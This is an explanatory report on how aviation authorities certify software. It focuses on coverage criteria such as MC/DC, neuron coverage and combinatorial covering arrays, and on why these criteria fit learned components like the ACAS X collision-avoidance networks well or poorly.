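# Coverage criteria and certification for autonomous aircraft and drones with learned components

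## How aircraft software is approved and what a learned component changes

To certify an aircraft design, a manufacturer must show an aviation authority that it is safe enough to fly. Much of the evidence for software comes from testing, so both sides need a way to decide when there has been enough testing. They use coverage criteria, which list what the tests must exercise and let an engineer state what fraction the tests have reached. The established criteria count parts of the program's code. They suit software that people wrote line by line, but they reveal little about learned components, which are parts of a system, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Engineers have proposed learned components for tasks such as finding a runway in a camera image and advising a crew how to avoid another aircraft. To assess how thoroughly such components have been tested,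 researchers have looked for measures that count flight conditions or data instead of lines of code.

### How a design gets approved

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves them in the European Union. The approval is a type certificate, which covers a design and its operating limits. To get one, applicants must show that the design complies with every applicable regulation. A means of compliance is a method the authority accepts for showing this. The FAA's *Issue Paper Process* (2014) lists analyses, tests and inspections as means of compliance.

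When the existing rules lack an adequate safety standard for a novel or unusual design feature, the authority writes a special condition, which is an extra rule for that one project. The FAA records a significant open question in a project in an issue paper, which sets out the issue, the FAA's and the applicant's positions, and a conclusion. The applicant must meet that conclusion to get approval. The FAA uses most issue papers to decide whether a particular means of compliance is acceptable.

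### From failure conditions to assurance levels

The amount of evidence the authority requires depends on what happens when a function fails. Engineers list the possible failure conditions and grade each by its worst effect. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for large aeroplanes, sets a probability target for each grade. Each grade also corresponds to a design assurance level, a letter that indicates how thorough the developers must be.

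| Failure condition | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour | Design assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No target | E |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less | D |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
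| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

The last target means one occurrence in a billion flight hours. One aircraft flying continuously would need about 114,000 years to log that many hours, so nobody can check the figure by flying. Engineers calculate the rate for hardware from the known failure rates of its parts. A design mistake has no comparable rate, because faulty software does the wrong thing every time it receives the inputs that trigger the mistake.

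For simple systems, exhaustive tests or direct inspection can find such mistakes. The FAA explains that for complex systems, exhaustive testing may be impossible because nobody can determine all the system's states, or impractical because it would take too many tests. Applicants may then rely on development assurance, which is planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that they have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. The more severe the possible failure, the more rigorous this work must be. The assurance levels therefore grade the development process, and a Level A rating does not mean that the software's failure rate has been measured at 10⁻⁹.

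An assurance level applies to a function, regardless of the technology that implements it. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) studied a neural network that identifies which device someone has plugged into an aircraft computer. The network is level D when it serves the cabin lights, but the same approach would need to meet level A for emergency lighting.

### The chain behind DO-178C

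DO-178C is the industry standard for airborne software. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises it as an acceptable means of compliance, though not the only one. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* matches the FAA text as far as practicable. DO-178C consists of objectives, activities that can satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence.

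Under DO-178C, the process begins with written requirements. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) lists several objectives, including that high-level requirements be accurate, consistent, verifiable and traceable to the requirements of the whole system. Developers refine these requirements until a programmer can write code from them, and record which code implements which requirement. Testers derive their tests from the same requirements, and coverage is measured last to check the tests.

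For example, a requirement might be that a horn must sound whenever the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. A tester checks the horn at 400 feet with the gear up, at 400 feet with the gear down, and at 600 feet with the gear up, and all three tests pass. A tool that records which lines ran then shows that the tests never ran a line that silences the horn at full engine power. Perhaps someone forgot a test, forgot to write down a requirement, or added behaviour that nobody asked for. Each possibility has a different remedy, and the passing tests alone would not have revealed the problem. Full coverage would have shown that the tests ran every line, but it would not have proved the program correct.

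The structural coverage required becomes stricter from level D to level A. Level D requires none. According to *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025), level C requires tests that execute every statement, and level B requires tests that exercise every decision. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), where tests show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

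### Where a neural network breaks the chain

A neural network is a long calculation done in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights, adds constants and passes on the result, often after replacing negative values with zero. Training sets the weights, which determine what the network does.

In supervised learning, engineers collect examples that pair an input with the right output and divide them into training, validation and test sets. A training algorithm repeatedly runs the network on batches from the training set, measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. The engineers use the validation set to compare versions of the network and decide when to stop training. In doing so, they gradually tailor their choices to that set, so they hold back the test set until the end. Performance on the test set estimates performance in service,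 provided that the test examples are independent of the others and resemble what the aircraft will encounter.

The engineers then freeze the network, so its weights no longer change and the same input always gives the same output. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports that the FAA separates such "learned" systems from "learning" systems, which keep adapting in operation, and will start with the learned ones. Freezing removes one source of unpredictability, but nobody can yet tell from the weights what the network will do with an untried input.

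An aircraft with a learned component still needs written requirements for the function as a whole, such as how often a runway detector must find the runway. Developers can also still trace and test the code that does the network's arithmetic, because it is ordinary software. But a programmer would normally turn the requirements into detailed rules, and in a network the training data take the place of those rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that people cannot interpret the network's weights, which limits any attempt to link them to requirements.

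This weakens testing. In the horn example, a test at 400 feet is reasonably good evidence about 390 feet, because a reader of the code can see that the same rule handles both. A network has no such written rule, so a pass on one camera image is weaker evidence about the next. Code coverage also stops being informative, because nearly the same instructions run for every input. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test can bring coverage to 100%. They also note that engineers train a network on powerful computers but run it on small embedded ones, and that this move can slightly change its output.

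Luettig and colleagues compared the existing standards for systems, software and hardware with machine learning practice. They also found that the standards do not directly apply, because data specify the models' behaviour, the models are uncertain and inspecting their internals has limited value. NIST (2022), the US standards institute, called structural and statistical coverage metrics relevant but "terribly inadequate" for many problems of autonomous systems, and set out to measure coverage of the input space instead.

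### Learning and autonomy are separate

NIST wrote of autonomous systems, a term often associated with machine learning. Autonomy concerns who or what makes the decisions in flight, and a system can be autonomous whether its behaviour was learned or written by hand. For example, a survey drone that follows stored waypoints and returns home when its battery runs low may fly without a pilot using only hand-written rules. In that case, the DO-178C chain applies to it in full.

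A system can also use a learned component without being autonomous. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, built a neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, who can ignore it. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it as a level D function for which the company and the FAA agreed on a means of compliance through an issue paper. Removing the pilot can make a wrong output more dangerous, and so raise the assurance level that a function needs, whereas learning makes a given level harder to reach.

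### The operational design domain

Before tests can cover a component's inputs, the relevant inputs must be defined. The operational design domain (ODD) defines them by stating the ranges and combinations of conditions in which the component is designed to work. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in EASA's usage, the ODD of a learned component covers both the operating conditions and the corresponding space of inputs.

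A delivery drone might use a neural network to judge from camera images whether it can land in a garden. The network's ODD might cover heights of 5 to 40 metres above the ground, in daylight, in dry weather or light rain, over grass or paving. It would exclude snow. It might also exclude a combination of conditions that it allows separately, such as wet paving and a low sun, which together cause glare that hides obstacles. The drone as a whole may have a wider domain than the network. For instance, it could cruise at night as long as it never relied on the network to land in the dark. Engineers use the written ODD to decide which data to collect and which conditions to test, and the drone's designers use it to determine when something else must take over from the network.

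### Collision avoidance as a worked example

Much of the research on coverage and proof for learned components in aviation uses airborne collision avoidance as its example. ACAS X is a family of systems that track nearby aircraft and issue an advisory, an instruction to manoeuvre, when there is a risk of collision. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes two of these systems. ACAS Xa is a replacement for TCAS II, the present system, and gives vertical advisories. ACAS Xu is for uncrewed aircraft and also advises turns. Both aim to prevent a near mid-air collision, which *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) defines as separation of less than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

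The designers of ACAS X did not write avoidance rules by hand, and did not train on recorded flights either. They described an encounter as a Markov decision process: a set of states (where the two aircraft are and how they move), a set of advisories, the probability of each next state, and a reward that penalises collisions heavily and needless alerts lightly. A computer then works out a score Q for every advisory a in every state s by repeating the update

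Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

until the scores settle. Here R is the immediate reward, T is the probability of moving to state s′, the sum runs over all next states, the maximum runs over the next advisory a′, and γ is a discount on later rewards. In flight the system looks up the current state and picks the advisory with the highest score.

The resulting table for the horizontal part of ACAS Xu took hundreds of gigabytes, according to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018). Thinning it out by a factor of 180 left 120 million states with five scores each, which still took over 2 gigabytes. The researchers judged that older certified avionics would need something under 120 megabytes. Because certifying new computer hardware is slow and expensive, they trained a neural network to reproduce the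 table, and the network needed 2.4 megabytes. Ordinary training, which minimises the average error in the scores, kept the correct turn advisory in only 72–74% of the relevant states, because the best and second-best scores are often close together. When the researchers penalised errors that could change the best-scoring advisory more heavily, the figure rose to 90–94%.

In millions of simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most safety and operational measures. But Julian and Kochenderfer stress that simulations sample a finite number of encounters and cannot guarantee how the network will behave in others. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes another way to compress the table, which involves no learning.

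Because parts of ACAS X were not public, Julian and Kochenderfer released two simplified research versions, VerticalCAS (VCAS) and HorizontalCAS (HCAS), inspired by early forms of ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu.

| | VerticalCAS | HorizontalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Intruder's relative altitude; vertical rates of both aircraft; seconds until horizontal separation is lost; previous advisory | Distance and bearing to the intruder; its relative heading; both speeds (held constant); seconds until vertical separation is lost; previous advisory |
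| Outputs | Scores for nine advisories: clear of conflict, do not climb, do not descend, and six commands to climb or descend | Scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, and weak or strong turns to the left or right |
| States in the table | 36.4 million | 21.8 million |
| Networks | 9 | 40 |

The nine VerticalCAS networks occupy 103 kilobytes, compared with 1.22 gigabytes for the table, and give the same advisory as the table 94.9% of the time. However, the networks handle only intruders in level flight, while the table covers 39 values of the intruder's vertical rate, so the like-for-like reduction in size is closer to 300-fold than 12,000-fold. Each network has 2,934 trained parameters, none of which corresponds to a sentence in a requirement.

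This example is easier to check than most learned components because the table supplies the correct answer at every grid point. Engineers can treat the table as a complete specification and count the points where the network's output differs from it. A runway detector has no such table. The research versions are also small. Christensen and colleagues put the full state spaces of ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu at up to four orders of magnitude larger than the tables they worked with, so a method that works on VerticalCAS may fail on the real system.

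Even for these few inputs, the ODD depends on the ranges chosen. Julian and Kochenderfer let the intruder be up to 8,000 feet above or below the aircraft. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) used the VerticalCAS variables as an ODD with a limit of 1,500 feet in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, to demonstrate a method rather than to certify a product. Tests that fully covered the narrower range would leave more than four-fifths of the wider one untested.

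## Structural coverage: exercising the code or the network

The three structural coverage criteria in DO-178C differ in how much of the program's logic they require tests to exercise. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains them for DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, in terms of conditions and decisions. A condition is a true-or-false expression with no logical operator in it, such as "the landing gear is up". A decision is the whole expression that the program evaluates, built from conditions with operators such as *and*, *or* and *not*.

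| Criterion | What the tests must do | Levels that require it | Tests for one decision with n conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Run every statement at least once | A, B, C | 1 or 2 |
| Decision coverage | Make every decision come out both true and false | A, B | 2 |
| MC/DC | Also make every condition both true and false, and show that each one can change the outcome by itself | A | Usually n + 1 |
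| Multiple condition coverage | Run every combination of conditions | None | 2ⁿ |

### MC/DC on a landing gear horn

Suppose the horn described earlier has a slightly fuller requirement. It must sound when the landing gear is up and either the aircraft is below 500 feet or the flaps are set for landing. The program evaluates the decision

(A or B) and C

where A means "below 500 feet", B means "flaps set for landing" and C means "gear up".

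A single test with all three conditions true sounds the horn and runs every statement, but it would also pass if the programmer had typed *and* in place of *or*. Hayhurst and colleagues quote the software engineer Glenford Myers, who called statement coverage "so weak that it is generally considered useless". Decision coverage needs a second test in which the horn stays silent, such as the same situation with the gear down. Those two tests would still pass if the horn depended on the gear and ignored altitude and flaps.

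MC/DC needs four tests:

| Test | A: below 500 feet | B: flaps set for landing | C: gear up | Horn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | False | True | Sounds |
| 2 | False | True | True | Sounds |
| 3 | False | False | True | Silent |
| 4 | True | False | False | Silent |

Tests 1 and 3 differ only in altitude and have different outcomes, so altitude by itself can change whether the horn sounds. Tests 2 and 3 show the same for the flaps, and tests 1 and 4 for the gear. If the programmer had typed *and* for *or*, the horn would stay silent in test 1. If the programmer had left out the gear, the horn would sound in test 4.

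The difference between four tests and eight is small, but it grows quickly with the number of conditions. Hayhurst and colleagues report a count of the logical expressions in five level A avionics units from 1995. About four-fifths of the roughly 20,000 expressions had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. Testing every combination of 36 conditions at 100 tests per second would take about 22 years, whereas MC/DC needs about 37 tests.

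Tests can achieve full MC/DC and still miss mistakes. If the programmer had typed 50 feet instead of 500, tests at 40 feet and 600 feet would satisfy the criterion and pass. Hayhurst and colleagues therefore recommend testing just below, exactly at and just above each threshold, which MC/DC does not require.

The score also depends on how the programmer arranged the logic. The horn's logic could be split into two statements, X = (A or B) and then (X and C). Three tests then achieve MC/DC on both statements, but none of them shows that landing flaps can sound the horn: low altitude with the gear up, landing flaps with the gear down, and neither low altitude nor landing flaps with the gear up.

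### What the criterion is for

Tests written from the requirements can show that the intended functions work, but they are much less likely to reveal a function that nobody intended, because no requirement describes it. Hayhurst and colleagues quote official guidance that gives this as the reason for the coverage objectives in DO-178B. Tests that cover every requirement and also exercise all the code are less likely to miss unintended behaviour.

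Any test that engineers add to close a coverage gap must also come from a requirement. A tester who reads the code and writes a test to match it is likely to treat whatever the code does as correct. That test would raise the coverage score and pass even if the code were wrong, and it could not reveal a requirement that nobody had implemented.

In *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, Hayhurst and Veerhusen report an industry survey in which many developers called MC/DC difficult and its cost exorbitant. In a 2023 NIST presentation, *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods*, Kuhn puts testing and verification at 88% of the cost of life-critical aviation software, compared with about half for consumer software.

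### Why code coverage is uninformative for a neural network

As mentioned earlier, a single test can bring a network's code coverage to 100%. The full case against using the measure on a network has four premises:

1. Code coverage is informative when different behaviour comes from different code. Tests that miss some behaviour then also leave some code unrun, and engineers can see the gap.
2. The program that runs a neural network is a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions. A picture of a runway and a picture of an empty field go through the same instructions.
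3. One input therefore runs nearly all the code. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, measured this on 15 networks that recognised digits and photographs, steered cars or detected malicious software. Ten randomly chosen inputs ran every line of code for all 15 networks, and for most of them a single input was enough.
4. The behaviour lies in the weights. Kuhn (2024), in *How Can We Provide Assured Autonomy?*, points out that the algorithm and code stay the same while the weights vary. The same test would give a well-trained network and one with random weights identical code coverage.

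A single picture can therefore score 100%, the same as a thorough test set. Coverage also cannot reveal unintended functions, because an unwanted behaviour in a network has no separate line of code that the tests could leave unexecuted.

The argument applies only to the network. An aircraft system also contains ordinary code that prepares the network's inputs and acts on its outputs. For example, some code must choose which of the nine VerticalCAS networks to run, and MC/DC works on that code as it does in the horn example.

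### Networks with ReLU units do branch

The claim that every input takes the same route needs a qualification, because most modern networks contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which are neurons that replace a negative sum with zero. A programmer could write this operation as an *if* statement, which is a decision with two outcomes.

An *if* statement that determines whether a unit is on or off hardly helps code coverage. A typical program has one such statement in a loop that handles every unit, so a single input that leaves one unit on and another off covers both outcomes. If a programmer instead gave each unit its own *if* statement, decision coverage would require tests that switch every unit both on and off. MC/DC would add nothing, because each decision has only one condition.

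The more useful structure is the activation pattern, which is the list of units that are on and off for a given input. As long as the pattern stays the same, the whole network reduces to one linear formula. When a unit switches, the formula changes. Each pattern is therefore comparable to one path through an ordinary program, and a tester might try to cover them all:

pattern coverage = patterns that the tests reach / patterns that exist

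Even a small network can have a very large number of activation patterns. In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) worked with small networks for reading handwritten digits. The smallest had 152 hidden units, which gives up to 2¹⁵², or about 6 × 10⁴⁵, patterns. Many may be impossible to produce, but working out which ones is itself hard, and Sun and colleagues consider this kind of coverage computationally intractable.

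Even one test per pattern would not show that the network behaves correctly throughout each pattern. Within a pattern, each output score is a linear function of the inputs, so two scores can cross. A collision avoidance network could therefore give different advisories for two encounters that share a pattern. Checking a whole pattern requires mathematical proof, which a later part of the report covers.

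### Counting neurons

Since code coverage is too easy to achieve and pattern coverage is impossible, researchers have looked for something in between. Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, the fraction of neurons that at least one test activates:

NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|

Here T is the test set, N is the set of neurons, out(n, x) is the output of neuron n for input x, and t is a threshold that the tester chooses. If a picture of a car activates five of a network's eight neurons, neuron coverage is 62.5%.

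The reasoning is that neurons tend to detect different features, so a test that activates new neurons exercises something new the network has learned. Pei and colleagues found some support for this. In a digit-reading network with 268 neurons, each image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, compared with 46 for images of different digits.

The measure also distinguishes between test sets that code coverage cannot tell apart. The ten inputs that ran all the code activated at most 33% of the neurons in any network, and under 4% in the networks that steered cars. These figures depend on the threshold, which was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, because a higher threshold lowers the score for the same tests.

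Pei and colleagues' tool, DeepXplore, uses neuron coverage to generate tests. It starts with an input on which several independently trained networks agree. It then alters the input step by step, both to make one network disagree with the others and to activate a neuron that no earlier test has activated. A disagreement suggests that at least one network is wrong, so nobody has to label the input. In one case, a driving network correctly turned left on a road image but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

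DeepXplore found thousands of such disagreements, but it also showed how easy full neuron coverage can be to reach. Starting from 12 road images, it covered every neuron outside the fully connected layers of the driving networks in about 10 to 12 seconds. A certification authority could hardly accept that coverage as a sign that testing is complete.

An example that Pei and colleagues use to motivate the method shows another weakness. They imagine a network with one neuron that detects noses and another that detects red. It mistakes a clown for a car because the clown's red nose activates both. Yet testing an ordinary face and a red car separately would cover both neurons without ever producing the combination that causes the error.

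### Finer measures of neuron activity

*DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) refines the on-or-off count. It records the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training data. Tests then add to coverage by producing outputs across that range or outside it. In the formulas below, N is again the set of neurons.

| Criterion | Formula | What counts as covered |
|---|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | sections reached / (k × \|N\|) | Each neuron's training range has k equal sections, and a test reaches one of them |
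| Boundary coverage | (U + L) / (2 × \|N\|) | U neurons rise above their training range in some test, and L fall below it |
| Strong activation coverage | U / \|N\| | Only neurons that rise above their range count |
| Top-k coverage | K / \|N\| | K neurons are among the k most active in their layer in some test |

Ma and colleagues also count top-k patterns, which are the different combinations of most active neurons across all layers. This count has no fixed maximum that testers could use as a target.

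Ma and colleagues tested whether the measures respond to faults by using adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to make the network give a wrong answer. They measured coverage on 10,000 ordinary digit images, then again after adding 10,000 adversarial ones. In one network, multisection coverage with k = 10,000 rose from 39.7% to 52.3%, boundary coverage from 9.1% to 16.2% and strong activation coverage from 13.5% to 27.7%. They concluded that higher coverage may mean a better chance of finding defects.

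However, the second test set was also twice as large, and adding tests cannot lower these scores. A third set with 10,000 more ordinary images would have shown how much of the increase came from size alone. The pattern count also had a problem on large photograph networks, where 5,000 ordinary images produced 4,999 patterns, making it little more than a count of the images.

Boundary coverage increases when inputs push neuron activations outside the range seen in training. Some of these inputs may be rare conditions that the aircraft will meet, but others may be images that no camera would produce or conditions outside the ODD, and the score does not distinguish between them.

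### Copying MC/DC inside the network

Sun and colleagues, whose team included researchers from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, tried to carry over the central idea of MC/DC. They treat a unit in one layer as a decision and the units that feed it as its conditions. For each pair of units in neighbouring layers, they look for two tests which show that a change in the earlier unit goes with a change in the later one. A change can be a switch between on and off (a change of sign) or a large enough change in value, which gives four criteria:

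| Criterion | Earlier layer | Later unit |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign (SS) | The chosen unit switches and no other unit does | Switches |
| Value-sign (VS) | The chosen unit's value changes and no unit switches | Switches |
| Sign-value (SV) | The chosen unit switches and no other unit does | Changes in value without switching |
| Value-value (VV) | The chosen unit's value changes and no unit switches | Changes in value without switching |

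For any criterion f, coverage is the share of pairs for which the test set T contains two suitable inputs:

M(f, T) = |{pairs p in O : f holds for p with some x₁, x₂ in T}| / |O|

where O is the set of all pairs. Sun and colleagues prove that SS coverage is stricter than neuron coverage, since a test set that leaves any hidden neuron inactive cannot reach 100% SS coverage. They also allow groups of units to take the place of single ones.

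Their paper illustrates the sign-sign criterion with a tiny network that has two inputs and three units in its first hidden layer. The first unit in the next layer computes 2 × (unit 1) − 7 × (unit 2) + 1 × (unit 3).

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Next-layer unit, before ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 (off) | 0.8 |
| (0, −1) | 0 (off) | 2 | 0 (off) | −14 (off) |

Unit 1 and the next-layer unit both switch off. Unit 2 does not switch, because a sum of exactly zero counts as on under the definitions of Sun and colleagues. The two inputs therefore cover the pair.

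But unit 1 did not cause the change. Its change alone would have lowered the sum only from 0.8 to 0, which still counts as on. The drop to −14 came from unit 2, whose value rose from 0 to 2. MC/DC on the horn holds the other conditions fixed, whereas SS coverage fixes only whether the other units are on or off, so it is weaker evidence of an independent effect than the comparison with MC/DC suggests.

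Sun and colleagues tested the criteria on ten digit-reading networks, each at least 97% accurate. Their search reached 87–100% SS coverage and at least 94% on the other three criteria. Between 2% and 21% of the test pairs it generated were adversarial examples, depending on the network and criterion. They found that a few non-adversarial tests were enough to reach high neuron coverage.

These results show that engineers can meet the criteria on small networks and find errors along the way, but not that the criteria helped find them. The search looked for the smallest change to an image that would cover a pair, and adversarial examples arise from such small changes. A similar search with no coverage target might have found as many errors.

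### Measuring surprise

*Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, 2018) bases coverage on the training data instead of on individual neurons. The method compares the outputs of a network's neurons for a new input with their outputs for the training inputs. The greater the difference, the more surprising the input. A good test should be surprising enough to exercise something new, but not so surprising that it is irrelevant to the task.

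*Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey, describes two ways to calculate surprise. One estimates how densely the training examples cluster around the new input's neuron outputs, so that a low density means high surprise. The other measures the distance between the new outputs and those for the training data. To turn surprise into coverage, the tester divides the range of surprise values into n intervals and counts the ones that the tests reach:

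surprise coverage = intervals that contain at least one test / n

Kim found that retraining networks on inputs sampled by their surprise improved accuracy on adversarial examples by up to 77.5%. This suggests that surprise is useful for choosing extra training data, but it is less clear that engineers can use it to decide when to stop testing. Tests of a runway detector could reach full coverage with one image in each interval of surprise, even if every image showed the same airport.

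### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

For a coverage criterion to count as evidence of safety, raising coverage should help find faults that the same number of similar tests would otherwise miss. Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on digit images with and without neuron coverage as a goal, which allows a fairly direct check.

| Run | Disagreements found without the coverage goal | With the coverage goal | Average change to the image without the goal | With the goal |
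|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871 | 776 | 237.9 | 283.3 |
| 2 | 789 | 680 | 194.6 | 253.2 |
| 3 | 734 | 658 | 170.8 | 182.7 |

Adding the goal reduced the number of disagreements by 10–14%. Pei and colleagues reply that this number is a poor measure because many disagreements can have the same cause, and that the tests became more varied. Their defence is reasonable, but they measured variety by the average difference between a generated image and its starting image, which does not show that the tests uncovered more distinct faults.

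Later researchers were more sceptical. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) notes earlier doubts about whether raising neuron coverage is a meaningful goal for generating tests, and adds that high coverage does not show that a testing method is effective. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) examined using coverage to rank large sets of unlabelled inputs so that engineers can check the most revealing ones first, and found it neither effective nor efficient.

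Researchers still kept proposing new criteria. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, lists more than a dozen proposed between 2017 and 2024. One of the most prominent is NeuraL Coverage (NLC), which measures how the neurons in a layer vary together. It sums the absolute covariances between all pairs of neurons in each layer, including each neuron's variance, and then sums the results across layers.

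Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, found that NLC lacks properties that a coverage criterion should have. Adding a test can lower the score, and running the same tests in a different order can change it. For example, if two tests give outputs of 0 and 10 for a single neuron, the variance is 25. A third test with an output of 5 reduces it to about 17, although the tests have now explored more of the neuron's range. This would be awkward in certification, because an applicant could improve a score by deleting tests and an authority might not be able to reproduce it. Kim and colleagues also question how the original experiments decided which test sets were better, which weakens the evidence that NLC performs well.

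The most informative recent experiment, in *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), tested older and newer criteria on five language models. It included the kind of control that the DeepGauge experiment lacked, comparing inputs that caused errors with inputs that merely contained added noise. The inputs that caused errors gained only 0.32% more coverage than the noisy ones, so most of the increase in coverage came from the inputs being new rather than from errors. Using coverage to guide test generation raised the number of adversarial examples by only about 3–5%.

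The criteria did better as measures of variety. In 26 of 33 combinations of model, task and criterion, coverage rose as expected when the test inputs were more diverse, and in 30 of 33 it rose when they came from more categories. Ren and colleagues therefore see some value in using the criteria alongside other methods, if the benefit justifies the extra computation. An engineer testing a runway detector might use neuron coverage to detect when a new batch of images adds almost nothing to the old one. This use would still need testing, because the experiments used digits, photographs, road scenes, software files and text.

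None of the results supports a rule that testing is sufficient once neuron coverage reaches a certain percentage. The FAA does not appear to be planning such a rule either. Bezzecchi and colleagues list the characteristics that the FAA expects applicants to address for a learned model, such as expected error, sensitivity to changes in the input and completeness of the data, and none of them involves counting neurons. Kuhn calls neuron coverage an indirect measure with an unclear relation to accuracy, and prefers NIST's approach of measuring the input space directly.

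## Interaction coverage: testing combinations of flight conditions

In Kuhn's alternative to counting neurons, engineers list the operating conditions that could matter, divide each into a few values, and count how many combinations of values the tests include. The count uses only the inputs, so it works the same way for a neural network as for hand-written code, and engineers can make it before running any tests.

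A factor is a condition that testers vary, such as wind, and its values are the settings it can take, such as calm or strong. A t-way combination is a choice of one value for each of t different factors, so a 2-way combination is a pair of values. Interaction coverage, or t-way coverage, is the share of these combinations that appear in at least one test:

t-way coverage = t-way combinations in the tests / t-way combinations that can occur

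A covering array is a set of tests for which this share is 100%. *Avocado* (2020), a paper on a tool that generates such arrays, uses the notation CA(N; t, k, v). Each of the N rows is a test, and each of the k columns is a factor with v values. Any t columns contain every combination of t values at least once.

### A drone with four factors

Suppose a delivery drone has a learned component that detects obstacles in camera images, and an operator can intervene by radio. The engineers choose four test factors with three values each: wind (calm, moderate, strong), light (day, dusk, night), obstacle (building, tree, wire) and radio link (good, weak, lost).

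There are 3⁴ = 81 ways to set all four factors. Two factors can be chosen in six ways, with nine pairs of values each, which gives 54 pairs. Three factors can be chosen in four ways, with 27 combinations each, which gives 108 triples. Nine tests are enough to cover all the pairs:

| Test | Wind | Light | Obstacle | Radio link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calm | Day | Building | Good |
| 2 | Calm | Dusk | Tree | Weak |
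| 3 | Calm | Night | Wire | Lost |
| 4 | Moderate | Day | Tree | Lost |
| 5 | Moderate | Dusk | Wire | Good |
| 6 | Moderate | Night | Building | Weak |
| 7 | Strong | Day | Wire | Weak |
| 8 | Strong | Dusk | Building | Lost |
| 9 | Strong | Night | Tree | Good |

Each test contains six pairs, and no pair occurs twice, so the nine tests cover all 54. Fewer than nine tests could not cover every pair, because wind and light alone have nine pairs and each test includes only one of them.

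Each test also contains four triples, so the nine tests cover only 36 of the 108. Suppose the drone hits wires only at night in strong wind. Test 9 combines strong wind with night, test 7 combines strong wind with a wire, and test 3 combines night with a wire, but no test combines all three. The drone could pass every test and still have this fault, even with 100% pair coverage.

Starting from an easy flight (test 1) and changing one factor at a time also gives nine tests. They include every value but only 30 of the 54 pairs, because no test combines two difficult conditions. Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues call this base-choice testing in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, and cite an experiment on five programs with 128 deliberately inserted faults in which it found as many faults as pairwise testing. Covering all pairs helps only when some faults need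 two unusual conditions together, and those programs apparently had few such faults that the base-choice tests missed.

### How the number of tests grows

The number of combinations rises quickly as engineers add factors:

| Factors with three values each | Pairs | Triples | Full combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54 | 108 | 81 |
| 10 | 405 | 3,240 | 59,049 |
| 20 | 1,710 | 30,780 | About 3.5 billion |

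The number of tests rises much more slowly, because each test covers one combination for every group of factors. A test of the four-factor drone contains six pairs, whereas a test with 20 factors contains 190. According to NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, the number of tests for n factors with v values each is proportional to

vᵗ · log n

Doubling the number of factors adds a modest number of tests, while raising t, the number of factors covered in combination, by one multiplies the total by about v, the number of values per factor. Kuhn and colleagues note that fewer than 27 tests can cover all pairs of values for any number of three-valued factors below 60. Testing every full combination of 59 such factors would take about 10²⁸ tests.

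How far covering arrays reduce the number of tests depends on each factor having few values. Covering all pairs takes at least as many tests as the product of the two largest value counts. In their VerticalCAS work, Stefani and colleagues divided relative altitude into 100 intervals, the time to closest approach into 60 and the aircraft's own vertical rate into 32. Covering all pairs would take at least 6,000 tests, and covering all triples would take 192,000, the total number of combinations. Covering arrays therefore suit a camera-based component, whose images depend on dozens of separate conditions, better than a collision avoidance network with a few finely divided inputs.

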